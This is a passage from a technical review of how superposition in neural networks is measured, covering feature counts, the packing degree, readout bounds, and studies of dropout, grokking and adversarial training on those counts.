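A value of $F$ above the width is weaker evidence, because it is easy to reach with a large dictionary. With 32,768 latents and 512 neurons, $F$ exceeds the width once the activation is spread evenly across 1.6% of the dictionary.

The complete ring is already an example of a layer with no distinct features where $F$ exceeds the width. Just the pentagon's five latents, with the same bias of −0.309, are enough to produce this result. By symmetry they give the ring an $F$ of exactly 5, and with the pentagon's decoder they explain about 98% of the ring's variance.

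The normal cloud also gives an $F$ of 5 with this dictionary, so $F$ does not distinguish it from the pentagon. The covariance does not distinguish them either, because it gives 2 for both.

Enlarging the dictionary is more informative. Five latents already reconstruct the pentagon perfectly, but extra latents keep improving the reconstruction of the ring, so a plateau in $F$ would be evidence for the pentagon.

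### Adding a test of recovery

To claim that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, one therefore has to show that their values can be recovered. Shi and colleagues build this into a measure that they call the packing degree. The researcher first specifies a list of features, a distribution of inputs, a class of permitted decoders and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set $A$ of features qualifies if

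- each feature in $A$ has a direction that overlaps with that of another feature in $A$, and
- a single decoder from the permitted class predicts every feature in $A$ with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $R^2$ is the fraction of the feature's variance that the prediction accounts for.

The packing degree is the size of the largest qualifying set divided by the width:

$$\kappa_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N} \max_{A \text{ qualifies}} |A|.$$

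A value above 1 means that the decoder recovers more features than the layer has neurons.

For the pentagon, the packing degree is 2.5 if the decoder may use a ReLU, because the readout described earlier recovers all five features exactly. With linear decoders it is 0 for any tolerance below one half. The best linear prediction of each feature is proportional to the projection onto that feature's direction, and it explains 0.08 of the feature's variance of 0.16, an $R^2$ of 0.5. Whether the same layer with the same inputs counts as superposition therefore depends on the decoder.

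The choice of inputs matters as much. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. When all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

A high packing degree means little if the list of features is uninteresting. For example, the layer that converts tokens into vectors has a separate vector for each token. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the width is 512 and the features are statements of the form "this is token number 17". Exactly one feature is active at a time, and a decoder can identify it by finding the nearest token vector. If the vectors are distinct and overlap with one another, as they do in practice, the packing degree with unrestricted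 decoders is about 98. The decoder does recover the features, but this reveals little about what the model has learned. A convincing list would contain properties that a researcher had independent reasons to expect, many of which could occur together.

### What different decoders can recover

A linear decoder faces a limit closely related to the one on spectral counts. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that any linear readout leaves at least $M-N$ features' worth of variance unexplained. The $R^2$ values can therefore add up to at most $N$. With 1,000 such features in 100 dimensions, the average $R^2$ is no more than 0.1, however well one chooses the readout. (The pentagon's values add up to 2.5 instead of 2 because its features are correlated: when one is active, the others are not.)

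This appears to contradict *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which proves that a linear readout can recover a number of features that grows exponentially with the width. The two results measure error differently. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng require the readout to be within $\varepsilon$ of each feature's true value, while $R^2$ compares the error with the feature's variance. A feature that is on with strength 1 for one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. If the readout is off by 0.1 on every input, the mean squared error is 0.01, which is ten times the variance, so the $R^2$ is about −9. A threshold at 0.5 would still correctly identify whether the feature is on for every input.

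In Garg and colleagues' construction, the required width depends mainly on $k$, the largest number of features active at once. The construction uses directions whose overlaps are all smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, so $k$ active features together cause an error of less than $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, random directions achieve this at a width of order $k^2 \ln M$, where $M$ is the number of features. The required width therefore doubles when $M$ is squared and quadruples when $k$ is doubled.

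They also prove that no other linear scheme does much better. The proof allows the direction that reads a feature to differ from the direction that stores it, so bounding the overlaps between the stored directions alone would not be enough. It instead considers the $M \times M$ table of how strongly each readout direction responds to each stored direction. The rank of this table is at most $N$, and a low-rank table with values near 1 on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. If the width is too small, there is a feature whose readout responds to at least $2k$ others by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and activating those $k$ features together produces an error above $\varepsilon$. The resulting lower limit on the width is of order

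$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{M}{k}.$$

This exceeds the width of order $k \ln(M/k)$ mentioned earlier for decoders that search for the sparsest explanation.

A ReLU does not close this gap. Garg and colleagues show that, when features are either on or off, the lower limit still holds after adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear readout. If the output separates inputs with the feature from those without it, the linear score must already separate them. A ReLU can make a large difference at a fixed size, as it does for the pentagon, but the required width still grows nearly as the square of $k$.

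These limits cover the worst case, in which the readout must work for every possible combination of $k$ features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. For any one combination fixed in advance, with randomly chosen directions, the readout needs to work only with high probability. Without noise, a sufficient width is

$$N \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2M}{\delta},$$

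where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Take a million features with 50 active at once, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. Vompa's formula gives a width of about 7,600, or 131 features per neuron. The construction for the worst case needs about 645,000 neurons, or 1.6 features per neuron. Language models do not meet Vompa's assumptions exactly, because training chooses their directions and related features tend to occur together. But a model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text, so the requirement for every combination is probably too strict.

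The limits on linear readouts also apply to the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, which is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU. Vompa points out that a transformer can, in principle, carry out the more powerful kind of decoding over several layers. A model might therefore store features too densely for an autoencoder to recover, even though its own later layers can use them. $F$ could then be too low, even if it already exceeds the width.

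### Certifying superposition from activations alone

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether any test could establish, from a layer's activations alone, that the layer holds more features than dimensions. Four years later, Shi and colleagues concluded that the question needs reformulating, because the answer depends on the list of features, the tolerance and the class of decoders, and activations alone specify none of these. They reached a similar conclusion about how many features a model has, since the number stored, the number a decoder can recover and the number the network can compute with may all differ.

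The first question can be answered if it is restated in terms of the packing degree, but they found no report of the packing degree for a trained network. The main obstacle is listing the features. Researchers can list the true features of an artificial dataset, but for a language model they would need more independently justified properties than the layer has neurons. For one layer of Pythia-70M, that means at least 513 properties, with labelled text for each.

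For models that play board games, researchers can identify many of the relevant properties from the rules and the position on the board. In one chess-playing model, sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.48 for how well they covered such properties. Probes, which are trained with labels to read out a property chosen in advance, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The activations thus contained information about the board that the autoencoder did not isolate, so a low feature count from an autoencoder does not imply that the layer has few features.

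To show that the packing degree is above 1, it is enough to find one decoder that recovers more than $N$ overlapping features. Showing that it is at most 1 is harder, because one would have to prove that no permitted decoder could recover any set of more than $N$ features from the list. Even then, the layer might store features that are not on the list.

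## What the counts have been used to conclude about training

Even if feature counts are inaccurate, comparing them can still correctly show that one way of training leaves a network with more features than another. Most published conclusions based on counts are comparisons of this kind. Bereska and colleagues used $F$ to study dropout, compression, sudden generalization and adversarial training, and they describe all of this work except the adversarial training study as exploratory.

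### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at every training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the bit-counting task described earlier. As the share of neurons switched off rose from 0 to 90%, $F$ fell steadily, by up to 50%. It fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

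Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store each feature on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Comparing the participation ratio over eigenvalues with the ratio over neurons could test this explanation. Copies of a feature add active neurons without adding directions of variation, so redundant storage should lower the first ratio relative to the second. Bereska and colleagues report neither ratio. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may simply have learned less of the task.

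### Compressed programs

In the experiment with compiled programs described earlier, $\psi$ for the reversal program was about 0.3 in the original 45 dimensions. It rose to 1 as Bereska and colleagues removed dimensions, but no higher. The compression step included a ReLU, which can remove small amounts of interference, so a purely linear readout does not explain the lack of superposition.

At the original width, a participation ratio could take any value up to 45, so a value near 12 would independently support the $F$ of 12. Once the width is below 12, a spectral count does not help, because it cannot exceed the width whether or not the features overlap. $F$ cannot rule out overlap either, as the pentagon with unequal shares showed. The compression matrix is better evidence, because its columns give the new direction of each of the 45 original dimensions, and the inner products of those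 columns show directly which dimensions overlap.

### Sudden generalization

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begin to answer unseen ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 53. The training data contained 40% of the possible pairs. They computed $F$ at 100 checkpoints of a single run, and it dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. They interpret the drop as the network replacing many memorised answers with a compact rule.

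Over the run, $F$ had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's complexity from how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. But this coefficient declined smoothly after an early rise, whereas $F$ fell abruptly. Any two quantities that fall during a run will be correlated, and even a straight decline and a single drop halfway through have a correlation of 0.87. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 adds little evidence if it treats the checkpoints as independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network.

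The timing of the drop is more informative than the correlation, but the drop could partly reflect a change in the size of the activations. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights. If the activations also shrank as the network generalized, the same sparsity penalty would have suppressed more latents. A spectral count would help because it needs no autoencoder and doesn't change when all the activations shrink equally.

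### Why adversarial training should reduce superposition

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. Elhage and colleagues argued that interference between features makes such examples easier to construct, because an attacker who wants to change the reading of one feature can also alter every feature whose direction overlaps with it. In adversarial training, the network also learns from adversarial examples paired with the correct answers.

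In the pentagon, the squared inner products of direction A with all five directions add up to 2.5, which is the number of features per dimension. An attack that spreads a change of fixed length over the five features can therefore move the linear reading of A $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$ times as far as it could if A had a dimension to itself. For $M$ features spread evenly over $N$ dimensions, the squared effect is $M/N$ times as large. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

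If superposition makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found a reduction in a brief test, but eliminating superposition took attacks as large as 80% of the input. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea further in toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons. Adversarial training made these models more robust and lowered their squared weight norm per dimension. In one pair of models, feature directions overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training as with it.

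### When $F$ rises and when it falls

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers and found that $F$ could rise or fall. They trained the classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 8 neurons to the 18-layer ResNet-18, at several widths. For each layer they trained a separate autoencoder with four latents per neuron and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, and they measured $F$ on clean and attacked images.

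| Setting | Largest reported change in $F$ |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Doubled |
| Ten classes | Fell by 60% |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Fell by 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Rose to four times the starting value |

To compare conditions, they fitted a straight line to $F$ against attack strength and divided its slope by the value of $F$ without adversarial training. A normalized slope of −1 means that $F$ falls by a tenth of its starting value for each 0.1 increase in attack strength. They averaged these slopes over layers, giving more weight to layers with more parameters. They combined the conditions in a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise estimates and allows the true effect to vary between conditions.

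Harder tasks had lower slopes. With tasks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 classes coded as 1 to 4, each step lowered the slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122). At an attack strength of 0.3, the strongest tested, this is a difference of 22% of the starting $F$ per step. Fashion-MNIST also had lower slopes than MNIST, by 1.467 on average. The paper gives an uncertainty of 0.156 for this difference, but its $t$ statistic of −2.4 implies an uncertainty about four times as large.

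Larger networks had higher slopes. In networks with one hidden layer, the slope rose by 0.220 (standard error 0.037) for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of neurons or filters. The smallest networks lost features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 the slope rose by 31.0 per unit of log width, but this figure is not comparable with the others. The CIFAR-10 attacks were probably much weaker, so a full unit of attack strength lies far outside the range tested.

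Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with capacity to spare add features to defend themselves, while networks short of capacity discard some. They leave several patterns unexplained:

- In some networks, $F$ rose under weak adversarial training and fell below its starting value under stronger training. A single slope describes such a curve poorly.
- The gap between $F$ on clean images and $F$ on attacked images varied unpredictably.
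- Some fully connected networks had a lower $F$ with two classes than with three.
- The results were statistically stronger for convolutional networks (p < 0.02) than for fully connected ones (p of about 0.09).
- The largest reductions came in the first layer of fully connected networks but the second layer of convolutional ones.

The design could also have contributed to the effect of network size, because $F$ cannot exceed the dictionary size, which here is four times the width. In a narrow layer that already has three effective features per neuron, $F$ can grow by at most a third, while in a wide layer with half a feature per neuron it can grow eightfold. This ceiling does not explain why $F$ fell in narrow networks, but it limits how far it could rise there. The ceiling also means that a layer whose $F$ quadrupled must have started with no more effective features than neurons, so some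 of the reported growth may have filled unused dimensions without adding superposition.

Pooling clean and attacked images also makes the results look more precise than they are, because it treats two measurements of the same network as separate observations. Attacked images can raise a count even when the network stays the same. In a ResNet-18 that Gorton and Lewis studied, a strong attack increased the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351. Bereska and colleagues matched the attacks on the test images to those used in training, so the images changed along with the networks.

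### The weight norm in toy models

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the reason behind the result of Gorton and Lewis, using the same toy model with 100 features and 20 neurons. The measure of superposition is the squared weight norm per dimension,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 ,$$

which is the feature count of Elhage and colleagues divided by the width. Half of the adversarial training loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones, with attacks limited to 10% of the average input length.

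Elimadi compared standard and adversarial training at four levels of sparsity, with each feature inactive on 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. At all four levels, adversarial training lowered $\Phi$ and increased the number of dropped features (those with directions shorter than 0.01). Elimadi chose these levels because the adversarially trained model consistently dropped more features there. At 70% and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 98% and above, both kept them all. Because the levels were selected this way, the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how general it is.

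To find out which features disappear, Elimadi strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. With standard training, the model kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features that an attack can easily change.

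The sizes chosen for the features nearly guarantee this outcome. An attack of 10% of the average input length is about 0.9 to 1.4 here, and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can create or erase one. An active strong feature has a value of at least 4.7, so the attacker can change it by less than a third. Real features probably don't divide so cleanly into weak and strong.

### Do the networks differ, or the measures?

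A fall in $\Phi$ need not mean that a model stores fewer features. If every direction shrinks from length 1 to 0.9, $\Phi$ falls by 19% even though no feature is lost. Adversarial training could favour such shrinkage, because shorter directions pass on less of an attack. $\Phi$ can also be too high. The toy model's readout reuses the matrix $W$, so to recover the pentagon's features exactly, the directions need a squared length of 1.45 to compensate for the negative bias. $\Phi$ is then 3.6, although there are only 2.5 features per neuron. $F$ would still be 5, because lengthening all directions equally leaves the mass shares unchanged.

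Rescaling does not explain all of Elimadi's result, however, because the number of directions shorter than 0.01, which are effectively absent, also rose. In the experiment with strong and weak features, the standard model at high sparsity stores 100 features and the adversarially trained one stores 30. If the dictionary recovered every feature and the directions had equal length, $F$ would fall from 41 to 30. That is a drop of only 27%, compared with 70% in the number of stored features, because the weak features had little activation to begin with.

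Removing the 70 weak features would hardly change the participation ratio. Together they account for about 0.3% of the variance, so removing them barely changes the covariance unless the strong features also change.

The networks also differ in whether their features are fixed in advance. A toy model has a set list of 100 features to reproduce. If standard training already stores all of them, adversarial training can only leave the number unchanged or reduce it. A classifier can develop features that nobody listed, so $F$ can rise. The toy model also has five features for every neuron, which makes it resemble the narrow networks in which Bereska and colleagues found a decline. On their account, $F$ should fall in the toy model too.

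But the increases in wide networks could still come from the measurement. Adversarial training can change the size of a network's activations, and Bereska and colleagues list no rescaling step before training their autoencoders. If the activations grew, the fixed penalty was effectively weaker, which can raise $F$ by splitting latents. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations in their ResNet-18 experiment because the distributions differed between networks.

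That experiment gave the opposite answer for the same type of network. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 and found lower reconstruction error for the robust versions at the same sparsity. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no alternative explanation. But the activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis's networks classified ImageNet photographs, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so a real difference between the networks could also explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how much this mechanism matters in ordinary deep networks.

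Other counts usually fall as adversarial robustness rises, although they measure different things. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of some weight matrices. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that effective dimensionality, a measure of model complexity, falls almost linearly as robustness increases. Resistance to random noise may not follow this pattern, since *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) associates it with a higher effective rank.

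The most direct test would apply both measures to the same networks. Neither Bereska and colleagues nor Elimadi reports $F$ for adversarially trained toy models, where the true features are known and calculating $F$ would take little compute.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference in $F$ between two networks is evidence about the networks only if the measurement treats both alike.

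- **Dictionary size.** Two layers of equal width need dictionaries of equal size. If the widths differ, several dictionary sizes for each layer will show whether the ceiling affects the result.
- **Sparsity penalty.** The same $\lambda$ has the same effect only after rescaling both sets of activations to a common size.
- **Reconstruction quality.** An autoencoder that misses more of one network's activity may also miss more of its features. Since equal penalties can leave unequal errors, it is better to train autoencoders with a range of penalties and compare $F$ where they explain the same share of variance.
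- **Input distribution.** Both networks should receive the same inputs, with separate results for clean and attacked ones. Because an attack targets a particular network, each network also needs testing on the attacks designed for the other.

It also helps if the networks perform a task equally well, since a network that has learned less may need fewer features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions in a language model. Elimadi trained two identical copies of GPT-2 Small on a billion more tokens, one with attacks on the vectors that represent the tokens and one without. The autoencoders for the two models had the same dictionary size, average number of active latents and amount of training text. Elimadi also rescaled the activations to a common length and repeated the training with three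 random seeds.

In the main test, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The adversarially trained model and the standard one were both more than 99% accurate. Over 1,000 prompts, the adversarially trained model had 1,196 active latents at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the standard one. Its reconstruction error was also 2.7% lower, so poor reconstruction cannot explain the lower count. On a second task, which involved comparing years, the adversarially trained model again used fewer latents (360 compared with 563), but it also performed worse, and the lower count may only reflect that.

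These are order-0 counts, so they do not show what happened to $F$, but the spectral evidence agrees with them. The covariance spectrum fell off more steeply in more robust models, and the participation ratio was lower, apart from a small reversal between two models of nearly equal robustness.

Fewer active latents did not always mean a simpler computation. Elimadi ranked each model's connections by their estimated importance to the first task and counted how many were needed to reproduce a given share of the model's performance. Both models needed about 1,000 connections to reach 85%, but to reach 95%, the adversarially trained model needed about 2,000 and the standard one about 16,000.
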